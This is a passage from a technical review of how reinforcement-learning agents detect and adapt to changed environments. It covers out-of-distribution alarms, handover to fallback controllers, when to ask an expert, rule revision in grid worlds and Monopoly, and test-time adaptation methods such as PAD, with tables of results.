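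Haider and colleagues then counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough to prevent a drop. To find the deadline, they replayed each safety-critical episode and froze the arm one step before the drop. If the object still dropped, they replayed the episode again, freezing the arm one step earlier each time until this prevented the drop. They counted an alarm as false if it came in an altered episode without a drop. The table shows the results for PEDM, with its published rates of timely alarms converted into numbers of episodes.

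| Change | Episodes with a drop | Preventable by freezing the arm | PEDM alarm in time | False alarms in episodes without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 51 | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 13 | 56% |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 29 | 98% |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 9 | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 | 100% |

On average over the five changes, PEDM raised a timely alarm in 65% of the episodes with a drop and a false alarm in 81% of those without one. The other two detectors did worse on both measures.

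The benefit of an alarm depends on the fallback. With the moving box, freezing the arm could not prevent 41 of the 68 drops, however early the alarm came. PEDM's timely-alarm rate for this change was only 29%, but its alarms came in time for 20 of the 27 drops that freezing could prevent.

With the heavier box, the fallback would always have worked if the arm had frozen early enough, which on average meant 19 steps before the drop. The observations contain positions and speeds but not weight, so the detector has little evidence of the extra weight until the arm starts to move the box. The detector that compares single states caught only 3 of these 30 drops. It did better than PEDM when the box was near the edge, catching 11 of 12, because an unusual position is visible in a single state.

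Most of the "false" alarms in this test are correct if "unknown" means any change in the environment, since the box was different, but false if it means only a change that leads to an accident. Haider and colleagues also consider the strictest definition, under which everything that did not occur in training is unknown. That definition makes it easier to argue that a system is safe, but it does not allow for the policy to generalize. They conclude that OOD detectors are sensitive but not very specific, and can't show an operator whether a detected change is dangerous.

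No detector stopped the arm in this study, since Haider and colleagues only compared the alarm times with the replays. If the arm had frozen at every alarm, PEDM would have interrupted 227 of the 302 altered episodes that had no drop. Freezing also leaves the box undelivered. Haider and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for whole episodes with the normal box. The rewards suggest that episodes last about 50 steps, so a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps, would interrupt about 40% of normal episodes.

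### What a false alarm costs

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the cost of a handover. Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 trips on dry ground and 20 on ice. Handing over to a slow controller costs $10 in delays, and it always prevents a fall if it happens in time. Without a timely handover, every trip on ice ends in a fall that costs $500. The total cost is:

cost = $10 × (false alarms + timely alarms) + $500 × falls

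| Setting | False alarms | Timely alarms | Falls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 20 | $10,000 |
| High threshold | 10 | 8 | 12 | $6,180 |
| Medium threshold | 50 | 14 | 6 | $3,640 |
| Low threshold | 300 | 18 | 2 | $4,180 |
| Always use the slow controller | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | $10,200 |

The medium threshold is cheapest here, even though 50 of its 64 alarms are false. If a handover cost only $2, the low threshold would be cheapest at $1,636. If only 2 trips in about 1,000 were on ice, the high threshold would be cheapest at about $710. To choose a threshold, the designer therefore needs an estimate of how common ice will be, which data from dry ground can't provide.

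If the robot's sensor readings contain no information about the ice, dry and icy trips are like worlds A and B, and alarms are equally frequent on both. With alarms on half of all trips, the average cost would be $10,100, halfway between the cost of never handing over control and the cost of always doing so. No alarm threshold can bring the average cost below that of the cheaper of the two.

These figures assume that every alarm leads to a handover. Mittag and colleagues warn that false alarms can train human operators to disregard alerts. At the low threshold, about 94% of the alarms are false. If an operator ignored half of all alarms at random, 11 trips instead of 2 would end in a fall, and the cost would rise from $4,180 to $7,090.

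### A video player that falls back on a simple rule

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tests handovers in a running system. The system uses Pensieve, an RL policy that chooses the picture quality for each few seconds of an online video. The score rewards high quality and subtracts penalties for changes in quality and for stalls, which happen when the chosen quality is too high for the network. The fallback, Buffer-Based, is a simple rule that chooses the quality based on how much video has already downloaded.

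Rotman and colleagues trained and tested Pensieve on six sets of network speeds, two from mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. Pensieve beat the simple rule in all six tests where the training and test data came from the same source. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the quality at random.

They compared three signals for switching to the rule:

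- *Novelty* of the recent network speeds, as judged by a classifier trained on normal data. Three unusual results in a row trigger the switch.
- *Disagreement among five policies* that differ only in their random starting weights.
- *Disagreement among five value networks*, which predict the return from the current state.

They set the thresholds for the two kinds of disagreement so that all three versions would perform equally well in familiar conditions. In those conditions, each did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because it sometimes switched unnecessarily. In the mismatched tests, all three had better average, median and worst-case results than Pensieve alone. Novelty detection had the best average and worst-case results, while the value networks had the highest single result.

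Disagreement among policies worked much less well, and its average was below that of choosing at random. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained policies can learn different but equally good strategies. One may keep a steady medium quality, for example, while another switches between high and low. The policies then disagree even in familiar conditions, so the threshold has to be high and the system misses many real shifts.

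A player that always used the simple rule would also have avoided Pensieve's failures in unfamiliar conditions. Detection is useful because it preserves some of Pensieve's advantage in familiar conditions. The task also suits a detector because the player directly observes what changed, the network speed. Rotman and colleagues don't describe a rule for returning control to Pensieve, so after one brief disturbance the user could lose Pensieve's benefits for the rest of the video.

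### A drone with two controllers

*Improving the Resilience of Quadrotors in Underground Environments* (Ward, Paral and colleagues, 2025) combined a fast learned planner with a slower safety controller. A simulated drone had to fly between two points at least 25 meters apart without colliding. Two of the four test environments were simple rooms with obstacles, and the other two came from scans of real underground spaces.

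The learned planner, FlowMPPI, uses a network trained on similar flights to generate 1,024 control sequences for the next 50 time steps. It simulates each one and averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with better results. Plain MPPI works the same way but samples its sequences at random around the previous controls. The safety controller uses a map to plan the entire route through a chain of obstacle-free spheres, then follows it.

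A monitor selects which controller flies the drone. It compresses the shape of the nearby surroundings into a short code and estimates how probable that code is given the training data. If the probability is too low, the safety controller takes over. In each environment, every method flew the drone between the same 100 pairs of start and goal points. The table lists success rates and average flight times.

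| Environment | Learned planner | Safety controller | Combination | Plain MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block (familiar) | 100%, 36 s | 100%, 40 s | 99%, 39 s | 98%, 35 s |
| Pillars (new) | 71%, 28 s | 94%, 60 s | 92%, 51 s | 93%, 37 s |
| Tunnels (familiar) | 88%, 43 s | 93%, 145 s | 92%, 46 s | 90%, 46 s |
| Chamber (new) | 76%, 38 s | 86%, 133 s | 84%, 51 s | 78%, 41 s |

The combination was faster than the safety controller in all four environments, and took less than half as long in the tunnels and the chamber. Its success rate was within 1 or 2 percentage points of the safety controller's in every environment. Ward and colleagues suggest that it succeeded slightly less often either because the monitor made mistakes or because the safety controller often took over in difficult positions, such as close to an obstacle.

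Part of the speed advantage seems to come from switching at the right moments. If whole flights in the chamber were instead assigned at random to one of the two controllers, the safety controller would have to fly 80% of them to match the combination's 84% success rate. Successful flights would then take about 116 seconds on average, compared with 51 seconds for the combination.

The combination has a less clear advantage over plain MPPI, which has neither a learned component nor a monitor. MPPI did about as well among the pillars and was 14 seconds faster. In the chamber, the combination succeeded in 6 more flights out of 100, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 or 6 percentage points, assuming independent flights. The flight times also cover only successful flights, so a method that fails on the long, difficult routes can look faster than it is.

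### Power grids and falling robots

The best fallback is often too slow for routine use. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, trained an RL agent to run a simulated local power grid, with a conventional optimization program as the fallback. The agent's critic makes several estimates of the distribution of returns. If these estimates disagree too much about the chosen action, the optimizer takes over.

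A wide spread of returns within each estimate does not trigger a handover, because it reflects ordinary risk from changing weather, prices or demand. But Zhang points out that slow deterioration, such as corroding conductors, shifts the grid's physical properties by small amounts that often look like random noise. The agent might then keep control even though the grid has changed.

A monitor can also predict accidents instead of detecting novelty, which could avoid the many alarms for harmless changes that Haider and colleagues observed. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains a monitor to estimate whether a walking humanoid can still avoid a fall. If a fall looks unavoidable or the estimate is too uncertain, a separate balancing policy takes over. This reduced falls at every tested level of pushing, especially when noise and sensor blackouts impaired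 the walking policy.

Hodge and colleagues describe a related method that calculates which states an RL controller could soon reach and hands over to a safety controller if any are unsafe. The calculation relies on a model of what the robot can do, and a model developed on dry ground may predict a recovery that is impossible on ice. The method may therefore still need a detector that checks whether its predictions come true.

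*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly notes that signals of distribution shift don't fully capture failures that build up through a series of related errors. Its monitor, Sentinel, checks for two symptoms of failure: erratic behavior, and consistent behavior that makes no progress on the task.

### Learning when to ask an expert

In the trials above, the fallback was part of the system, and designers could test it with the rest of the system. An agent that asks a person for help may never have worked with that person before. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this situation, YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". The figures below come from this first version of the paper. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later published a revised version, *YRC-Bench*.

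A *novice* policy has mastered the training tasks but faces harder or unfamiliar ones at test time. An *expert* can do the test tasks well. At every step, a *coordination policy* decides which of the two acts, so it can return control to the novice after handing it to the expert. It may use the observation and the novice's internal features, but not the expert's reasoning. It is trained without access to the expert or the test tasks.

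Each step by the expert costs a fraction α of R̄, the average reward per step that the expert earns when working alone:

reward = environment reward − αR̄

Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2. The novice alone earns 4, and the two together earn 8 if the expert takes 20 of the 50 steps. Their scores after the cost of help are:

| α | Novice alone | Expert for 20 steps | Expert throughout |
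|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 7.6 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The expert should do everything when α, the penalty for using the expert's help, is small, but sharing the work is best at α = 0.4. Since users will differ in how much they value the expert's time, Danesh and colleagues test each method at several values of α and use the area under the resulting curve as its overall score.

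A coordination policy usually hands control to the expert when a confidence score falls below a threshold. One method chooses this threshold without the expert or the test tasks by simulating the test. The simulation uses the training tasks as the test tasks, the fully trained novice as the expert, and a weakened copy of the novice, trained for half as long or on a tenth of the demonstrations, in the novice's place. The method tries many thresholds in the simulation and keeps the one that performs best.

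The weakened copy should struggle with the training tasks about as much as the real novice will struggle with the test tasks. The designer therefore needs to know how badly the novice will do in the new conditions. This is a strong assumption for shifts that nobody has foreseen, though Danesh and colleagues consider it minimal. They excluded environments in which they couldn't make a suitable weakened copy, so the simulation may work less well in general than it did in their experiments.

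They trained and tested more than 2,600 coordination policies from 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The shifts included larger mazes, harder game levels, and objects with new shapes and colors. No single method was best in more than 3 environments, but methods that used the simulated test came first in 14. One of the more successful methods called the expert at random, at a rate set using the simulation.

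Calling the expert at random may do well because some shifts make a task harder throughout. If the novice struggles everywhere in a new level, performance depends on how much of the level the expert plays, not which part. A handover trial should therefore include a version that hands over control at random, as often as the alarm does. Neither the video study nor the drone study included one.

For comparison, Danesh and colleagues used RL to train an "oracle" coordination policy on the test tasks with the real expert, which the benchmark's rules forbid. The ordinary methods came close to the oracle in only three environments. In one robot-arm task, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest oracle scored 0.83 and the best ordinary method scored 0.73. The gaps were larger in the other four robot-arm tasks.

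To locate the problem, they replaced one part of each method at a time. Choosing the threshold using the real test tasks helped little in most environments. Replacing the simple threshold rule with the oracle's neural network improved results greatly in 10 of the 19. They conclude that the simulation was usually good enough, and that a single threshold on a confidence score is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask.

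In 10 environments, scores based on the novice's action probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD, the only OOD detector in the comparison. But that detector used default settings, and the paper's appendix describes it as calling the expert when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would be in the most familiar states. Unless this is only an error in the text, the comparison understates what OOD detection can do.

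In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle also did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that a novice trained to work alone doesn't learn features that make its uncertainty easy to detect. The observation can contain a reason to ask for help that is missing from the features, like the frost that our robot's network ignores.

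In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in AI coding agents. Leading models scored between 75% and 89% with complete instructions, but between 4% and 24% when they had to notice for themselves that the instructions were ambiguous. Elfeki and colleagues report that RL training can close this gap in judgment.

The experts in YRC-Bench are other programs, which respond immediately and carry the same penalty for every step. A human expert needs time to understand the situation, may make mistakes, and may find ten short interruptions more tiring than one long one. The benchmark's experts had also either trained on the test conditions or followed rules written for the task. Asking for help works in the benchmark because the expert already has the knowledge that the novice lacks, but no expert may have that knowledge when a condition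 is new to everyone.

### Evidence from systems in use

None of these studies reports on a system in everyday use. The humanoid study comes closest because its monitor ran on a physical robot, but its published fall rates come from simulation. We therefore have no figures for how often a deployed RL system hands over control, how many of its alarms are false, or how operators respond to them over months of use.

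*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) recommends that evaluations for deployment calibrate thresholds on separate clean data and measure false alarms, misses and usable lead time. Some of these are hard to measure in a field study, because once a robot has handed over control, nobody can observe whether its own policy would have caused an accident. Haider and colleagues could check this only because they could rerun the same episode in a simulator.

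## Experiments in which the rules of the environment change

If a rule of the environment changes permanently, handing over control may not be enough, and the agent may have to learn the new rule while it works. Researchers call such a sudden, unforeseen change *open-world novelty*. They mostly study it in grid worlds and games, where they can change one rule and keep the rest fixed.

Balloch sorts these changes by their effect on the length of the best solution. A *barrier* lengthens the solution, as when a door starts to need two keys instead of one. A *shortcut* shortens it, as when lava becomes harmless. A *delta* leaves the length about the same, as when a different key opens the door. Barriers and deltas usually make the old policy fail, but shortcuts don't.

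In the adaptation experiments below, the agents still receive rewards after the rules change. Their task is therefore easier than that of a robot that has to update its policy without rewards.

### A world model's surprise as an alarm

A world model predicts how the environment will respond to actions. PEDM does this for individual sensor readings, but with camera images it would have to predict thousands of pixels. DreamerV2, a widely used world model, instead compresses each image into a compact internal state and predicts that. At every step, it estimates the current internal state twice, once from earlier images and actions alone and once with the new image added. Training pulls the two estimates closer together, so in a familiar environment the new image changes the estimate very little.

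The gap between the two is the model's surprise, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

This is zero if the distributions P and Q are the same, and large if Q gives a low probability to something that is likely under P.

An alarm also needs a threshold. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, calculate one from the model itself, afresh at every step. Their detector raises an alarm if

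D(both ‖ history) > D(both ‖ neither) − D(both ‖ image)

"Both" is the estimate from the history and the image, and the other terms are the estimates from the history alone, the image alone, and neither. The left side is the surprise. The right side measures how much closer the estimate from the image alone is to "Both" than the estimate from neither is.

Suppose the internal state records only whether a door is open. With no information, the model gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. After the agent turns the key, the model uses the history to predict an open door with a probability of 0.95. It gives the door's true state a probability of 0.9 from the image alone and 0.99 from the image and history together. If the door opens, the surprise is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.57, so there is no alarm. If the door stays shut, the surprise is 2.91, which exceeds the same threshold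 and raises an alarm.

If the state also records nine other independent facts, and the model predicts all of them as well as it normally predicts the door, the threshold adds up to 5.7 over the ten facts. The surprise is only 3.1 when the door stays shut, so the detector misses the change. This threshold needs no tuning, but it can be too high to detect a change that affects a small part of the scene.

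Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the detector in grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots observed through a camera. In familiar conditions, its false-alarm rate was at most 1% in every environment, while RIQN's averaged 28% on the robots and 31% on the Atari games. The detector raised an alarm almost immediately when the cars in the game Freeway became invisible, but took an average of 46 steps to detect changed gravity in Seaquest.

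It did worst on a four-legged robot with changed damping, where its AUROC was 0.51 and the delay averaged 90 to 113 steps. RIQN did no better there. A different threshold wouldn't have helped, because the AUROC depends only on the model's surprise, which contained almost no evidence of this change.

Another test showed that the alarm depends on where the agent went during training. The team disabled the goal square in a grid world and counted an alarm as correct if the agent was interacting with the disabled goal. Accuracy was only 0.49. The agent had learned to walk from left to right through a door, so the world model's training data included few views of the door from the other side, and those views set off false alarms. Training the agent from both sides of the map raised accuracy to 0.91.

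### How WorldCloner revises a rule

DreamerV2 stores its knowledge in the weights of a network, and changing those weights may take many examples. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, which stores its knowledge as a list of explicit rules. Each rule consists of conditions on the state, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent has the yellow key and stands in front of a locked door, the action "unlock" unlocks the door. WorldCloner's policy is still a neural network.

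The rules use a fixed set of features: the type, color and position of each object, the agent's position, direction and inventory, and whether each door is locked, unlocked or open. The system works as follows:

1. **Learn the rules.** If no rule fits a transition, WorldCloner adds one for exactly that state. If a rule has the right action and effect but doesn't cover the state, its range expands. For example, after forward steps to the right have worked at positions (1, 2) and (4, 6), the rule covers all 20 squares in the rectangle between them. If the agent then hits a wall in that rectangle, WorldCloner splits the rule around the exception and adds a new rule for the wall.
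2. **Watch for violations.** Once the policy and the rules are good enough, learning stops. An alarm follows if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions from the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits.
3. **Revise the rule.** Suppose the yellow key no longer works. A rule that "unlock" has no effect replaces the old one, which WorldCloner deletes because no part of its range remains valid.
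4. **Retrain the policy.** The agent learns from a mixture of 60% real and 40% imagined experience, in which the rules simulate the environment. In imagination, it can reach the door with the yellow key many times and fail each time, so the estimated return from going there falls and the policy starts to try other things.
5. **Add what the agent discovers.** When it eventually tries the blue key in the real environment, the door opens and a new rule enters the list. Imagined experience can now help to teach the new route.

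A single observation is enough to revise a rule. But until the agent has tried the blue key, no rule includes the fact that it works, so the agent can't learn this from imagined experience.

### Real steps and policy updates

Balloch and colleagues compared WorldCloner with DreamerV2, which trains its policy only on imagined experience, and with *PPO* (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that learns a policy without a world model. WorldCloner also uses PPO to train its policy. The baselines have no novelty detector, so they kept learning throughout. The figures below are averages over three runs. An agent counts as recovered when its performance reaches 95% of its final post-change level.

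| Change | Method | Real steps to recover | Policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different key opens the door | PPO | 2,250,000 | 2.25 million |
| | DreamerV2 | 530,000 | 382 million |
| | WorldCloner | 980,000 | 1.63 million |
| Lava becomes harmless | PPO | 139,000 | 0.139 million |
| | DreamerV2 | never | never |
| | WorldCloner | 83,000 | 0.138 million |
| Lava becomes deadly | PPO | 2,080,000 | 2.08 million |
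| | DreamerV2 | 1,050,000 | 756 million |
| | WorldCloner | 1,070,000 | 1.78 million |

WorldCloner needed 40% to 56% fewer real steps than PPO. For the new key, DreamerV2 needed about half as many real steps as WorldCloner but made more than 200 times as many policy updates. For the deadly lava, it needed about the same number of steps as WorldCloner but made more than 400 times as many updates.

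In all three tests, WorldCloner's number of updates equals its number of real steps divided by 0.6, so the updates seem to count each real or imagined step once. By this count, WorldCloner needed as much training as PPO to adapt to harmless lava, but some of its steps were imagined instead of real. Taking fewer real steps helps a robot that could damage itself while practicing, but it doesn't save computation here.

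Revising the rules takes up little of WorldCloner's recovery time. In an empty grid, it learned nearly perfect rules from scratch in about 2,000 steps. After the key changed, it took almost a million steps to recover, presumably because the agent had to find the blue key and the policy network had to learn the new route. In some runs, WorldCloner and DreamerV2 both found the new solution early but didn't settle on it.

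DreamerV2 did not find the shortcut across the lava in 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so the policy it trained avoided lava, and the world model received no data to correct the prediction. The policies of PPO and WorldCloner varied enough to step on the lava occasionally, but both took more than 25,000 steps to react.

The 95% criterion works badly when a change opens a shortcut. The agents scored 0.972 before the lava became harmless and 0.991 after they adapted. The old route already gave 98% of the final score, so an agent that learned nothing would count as recovered. The published step counts for this test must come from a different reading of the criterion or reflect a temporary drop in performance.

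The comparison also favors WorldCloner because its rules use ready-made features such as "door locked", while DreamerV2 has to learn its own. All the tests used small, deterministic grids, where a rule that fails has almost certainly changed.

### Adapting without an alarm

PPO recovered from all three changes without a detector, which supports the point in Balloch's dissertation that adaptation doesn't require one. The experiments don't show whether detection helps, because Balloch and colleagues didn't test a version of WorldCloner that learned all the time. WorldCloner's advantage over PPO may come entirely from the imagined experience.

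An alarm lets the designer switch learning off in normal conditions, which saves computation and keeps the policy from drifting. But if the alarm misses a change, the agent doesn't adapt at all.

The agent needs experience of what has changed, with or without an alarm. To find the best way to get it, Balloch compared plain PPO with ten versions that each added a different exploration method. The table shows the average number of steps, in millions, that four of the eleven took to recover. The last column is for a simulated two-legged walker whose thighs doubled in length.

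| Method | Different key | Lava becomes deadly | Longer thighs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets (random noise in the network's weights) | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3 (extra reward for visiting diverse states) | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| ICM (extra reward for surprising results of actions) | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

Random noise and diversity helped most overall, though results varied widely between runs. Balloch suggests that ICM does badly because it counts only surprises caused by the agent's own actions, so it may steer the agent away from changes with other causes. NoisyNets did well in all three tests but failed to find the shortcut across harmless lava.

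These averages leave out every run that failed to recover, so a method that recovers rarely but quickly can look good. For the harmless lava, six of the eleven methods have the same average, 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. They probably met the criterion at the first measurement, which again suggests that meeting the criterion doesn't show which methods found the shortcut.

NovGrid, a grid-world test suite that Balloch helped develop, measures recovery in several ways. Suppose an agent scores 0.97 before a change and 0.10 just after it, with learning switched off. It scores 0.30 after one episode of learning and eventually levels off at 0.96. NovGrid reports the initial drop of 0.87, the two later scores, and the number of steps needed to recover. When the change adds a shortcut, the initial drop is zero, so the final score is the most useful of these measures.

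Balloch also changed which past experiences Dreamer learns from. Dreamer normally draws them at random, so just after a change, most still come from the old environment. In the modified version, the world model mostly uses recent and badly predicted experiences, while the policy uses those for which the critic is most accurate. When the walker's thighs became shorter, this version adapted about 1.5 times as fast as ordinary Dreamer. It was no faster than Curious Replay, the earlier method whose sampling rule it uses for the world model.

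### House rules in Monopoly

Two years before WorldCloner, *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (Peng, Balloch and Riedl, 2021) proposed a similar system for Monopoly, which many families play with their own rules. The system stores facts as a *knowledge graph*, a network of statements that each link two things by a relation, such as a property and its price. A second graph contains the rules. For example, a player who rolls a 5 on Baltic Avenue moves to Vermont Avenue.

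The agent first plays enough games to learn the facts and rules that normally stay fixed, then flags any change in them. It can see a changed price at once, but it would detect a die with a different number of sides only from the frequencies of many rolls.

A separate research team created altered versions of the game and gave Peng and colleagues only a very broad description of what might change. Their system detected 73.8% of the changes, each in a single step, and raised no false alarms. This is a stricter test than most in this field, because Peng and colleagues couldn't adapt their detector to the changes. They don't report how many versions there were.

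To test adaptation, Peng and colleagues raised the price of some properties to $1,499 or cut their rent to zero. The agent's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from about 48% to about 25%. With further training, it recovered to about 50%. An otherwise similar agent without the knowledge graph reached the same level but took longer.

The faster recovery came from giving the policy the graph of facts as an extra input. Peng and colleagues also proposed retraining on imagined games, but they tested only how well the rule graph predicts the next state. The prediction error fell quickly over the first few training examples but never reached zero. WorldCloner provides more direct evidence that imagined experience helps, although in a much simpler environment.

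### Changes that the rules cannot express

WorldCloner can revise a rule only in terms of the features it already has. These were enough in its three tests because they include key color and lava. Balloch and colleagues did not test a change that depends on a feature WorldCloner lacks, but we can infer from their procedure how it would respond.

One of the changes in NovGrid requires the agent to give the "pick up" command twice in a row. WorldCloner's features don't include the previous command. The first attempt violates the rule, but the second has the expected effect, so an agent that repeats the command never causes two violations in a row. WorldCloner therefore raises no alarm, and the agent loses only one step per key.

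If the agent needed three "pick up" commands to get the key, the first two failures would raise an alarm, and WorldCloner would replace the old rule with the false rule that "pick up" has no effect. Imagined experience would then teach the policy that walking to the key is useless. If the agent still gave a third command, it would get the key, and WorldCloner would have to reverse the revision.

Balloch and colleagues intend their rules to allow for chance, such as a lock that sometimes sticks. "Pick up" would then seem to work at random about a third of the time, so a single command would sometimes succeed in imagined experience, though it never would in the real environment. The policy might learn to try once and move on if that fails, and so never get a key.

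A hidden cause can also produce a false rule that fits all the data. Suppose a door now opens only during the day, whichever key the agent uses, and the agent can't observe the time. If it happens to try the yellow key three times at night and the blue key three times by day, the rule list will link the result to the key's color, which fits all six attempts. Retraining on imagined experience would then teach the agent to fetch the blue key even at night, and more imagined experience would only reinforce the mistake.

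The Monopoly agent is more flexible because its graph can add new objects and relations, but only those that appear in the observations. Peng and colleagues suspect that their rule graph still makes errors because it lacks information or overfits some relations. The changes that their detector missed might have shown which kinds of rule the graph couldn't express, but the testers kept those changes secret so that they could reuse them. Peng and colleagues note that the agent's win rate didn't always fall in those games, so some of the missed changes may not have mattered.

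Balloch's dissertation also describes a neural world model whose internal state includes named concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On recordings of robot-arm tasks, the model identified these concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9%. Balloch considers it unrealistic to expect any list of concepts to cover everything relevant, so the model has another component for whatever the list omits. This component could represent the time of day if the camera images show a window, but not if the door's timer is hidden inside the lock and the room always looks the same.

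## Experiments on adapting a policy without rewards

The agents in the grid worlds and Monopoly games could correct their behavior because they still received rewards after the rules changed. A robot in use seldom receives rewards. A simulator can calculate them from the exact position of every object, but in a real kitchen nothing measures how well the robot is doing. Researchers have tried to build a substitute objective, or *proxy*, from the robot's observations and actions, which are still available. They hope that a policy that improves on the proxy will also improve on the task. Changing a trained policy this way during use is an example of *test-time adaptation*.

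### Predicting the action between two images

Much of this work goes back to PAD (policy adaptation during deployment), which Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*. PAD's network has an encoder, which turns camera images into features, and two heads that use those features. One head chooses the actions. The other receives the features of two successive images and predicts the action that the agent took between them. This is an *inverse dynamics* task, and it needs no human labels because the agent knows which action it took. The error for one transition is:

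L = ‖a_t − h(f(s_t), f(s_{t+1}))‖²

Here f is the encoder, h is the inverse dynamics head, and s_t and s_{t+1} are the two images. Training minimizes J + αL, where J is the usual RL loss and α sets the weight of the extra task, so the encoder learns features that serve both heads. During use, J is no longer available, and PAD repeats the following steps:

1. Receive a new image.
2. Predict the previous action from the last two images and calculate the error.
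3. Take one gradient step to reduce the error. This changes the encoder and the inverse dynamics head but not the policy head.
4. Choose the next action with the updated encoder.

Suppose the light is dimmer than in training, so the encoder registers only half of each leg movement. The inverse dynamics head will then predict about half the torque the robot applied. Reducing this error pushes the encoder to register the full movement again, which gives the policy head the kind of input it had in training.

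The same update can also treat a change in dynamics as a change in appearance. On ice, a given torque may move the foot further than it did on dry ground, so the head predicts a larger torque than the robot applied. PAD may then shrink the features for foot movement even though the camera image was accurate.

If the encoder were trained by predicting the next features from the current ones and the action, it could make the task trivial by giving every image the same features. This wouldn't work with inverse dynamics, because constant features contain no information about the action.

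### What PAD gained

Hansen and colleagues trained agents on nine simulated control tasks with camera images, then changed the colors of the scene at random. Scores in these tasks can reach 1,000. They compared PAD with the same network without updates and with *domain randomization*, training on many random variations of the environment. The table shows four of the nine tasks.

| Task | Same network, no updates | PAD | Domain randomization |
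|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 406 | 468 | 594 |
| Walker, stand | 743 | 797 | 715 |
| Finger, spin | 757 | 803 | 465 |
| Cheetah, run | 121 | 159 | 145 |

PAD outperformed the fixed network in all nine tasks and domain randomization in six. On the walking task, it scored well below domain randomization and 54 points above an ordinary agent trained without the inverse dynamics task, which scored 414. PAD can be trained without knowing what will change, but the domain randomization agent was trained on colors from the same distribution as the test colors, with less variation, so its designers had largely anticipated the change.

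PAD's updates accumulate over an episode. In walking episodes ten times the normal length, PAD raised the score from 3,830 to 5,505, a gain of 44% compared with 15% in normal episodes. When the team discarded each update after one step, the score in normal episodes was 441 instead of 468. In the original training environment, PAD left performance almost unchanged, so these agents could adapt all the time without a detector.

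The team tested two tasks on a real robot arm: reaching for a target and pushing a cube to it. Each task had three versions, with 25 attempts per version: a setting similar to the simulator, a patterned tablecloth that also increased friction, and moving disco lights. The fixed network succeeded in 118 of 150 attempts, domain randomization in 119, and PAD in 136. The largest gain in pushing was on the tablecloth, from 16 to 22 successes.

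The arm faced changes in friction as well as appearance, so the team also tested altered physics in simulation. When they changed the object, the arm's mounting position and its speed together, PAD raised the success rate from 48% to 76%. PAD made little difference when only the mounting position changed (86% without updates, 84% with them). It helped with most of these changes despite the risk of misreading dynamics as appearance.

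### When the proxy doesn't suit the task

PAD's main result is an improvement over the same network without updates in 31 of 36 test environments. This counts any improvement, however small, and includes four environments in which PAD used a different proxy.

Those four were versions of a 3D maze, where the agent collects green columns and avoids lanterns. The new proxy was to rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and predict the rotation. Hansen and colleagues also tested inverse dynamics in the maze, with the following average returns:

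| What changed | Inverse dynamics, no updates | Inverse dynamics, PAD | Rotation, no updates | Rotation, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| Floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| Ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| Lighting | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

In all four mazes, rotation updates helped the agent and inverse dynamics updates made it worse. On the control tasks with random colors, rotation updates helped in only four of nine. If PAD had used inverse dynamics everywhere, it would have improved the agent in 27 of the 36 environments.

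Hansen and colleagues suggest that rotation suits tasks that require an understanding of the scene, while inverse dynamics suits motor control. They also suspect that predicting one of a few discrete actions is so easy that the encoder learns little from it. Either explanation could be right, but a designer has to choose the proxy before deploying the agent. Without rewards, an agent whose return falls from 239 to −460 can't directly detect the drop, and it will keep updating.

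### A re-test with stronger distractions

Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021) later tested PAD on the same nine control tasks in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, with stronger changes to the background, colors or camera position. Their rival method, ILA, stores features from the training environment. It then trains a second network to distinguish these from features in the new environment, and adjusts the encoder until the two sets are hard to tell apart. The policy scored an average of 835 without distractions.

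| What changed | No adaptation | PAD | ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 213 | 279 | 425 |
| Colors | 230 | 271 | 402 |
| Camera position | 319 | 326 | 412 |

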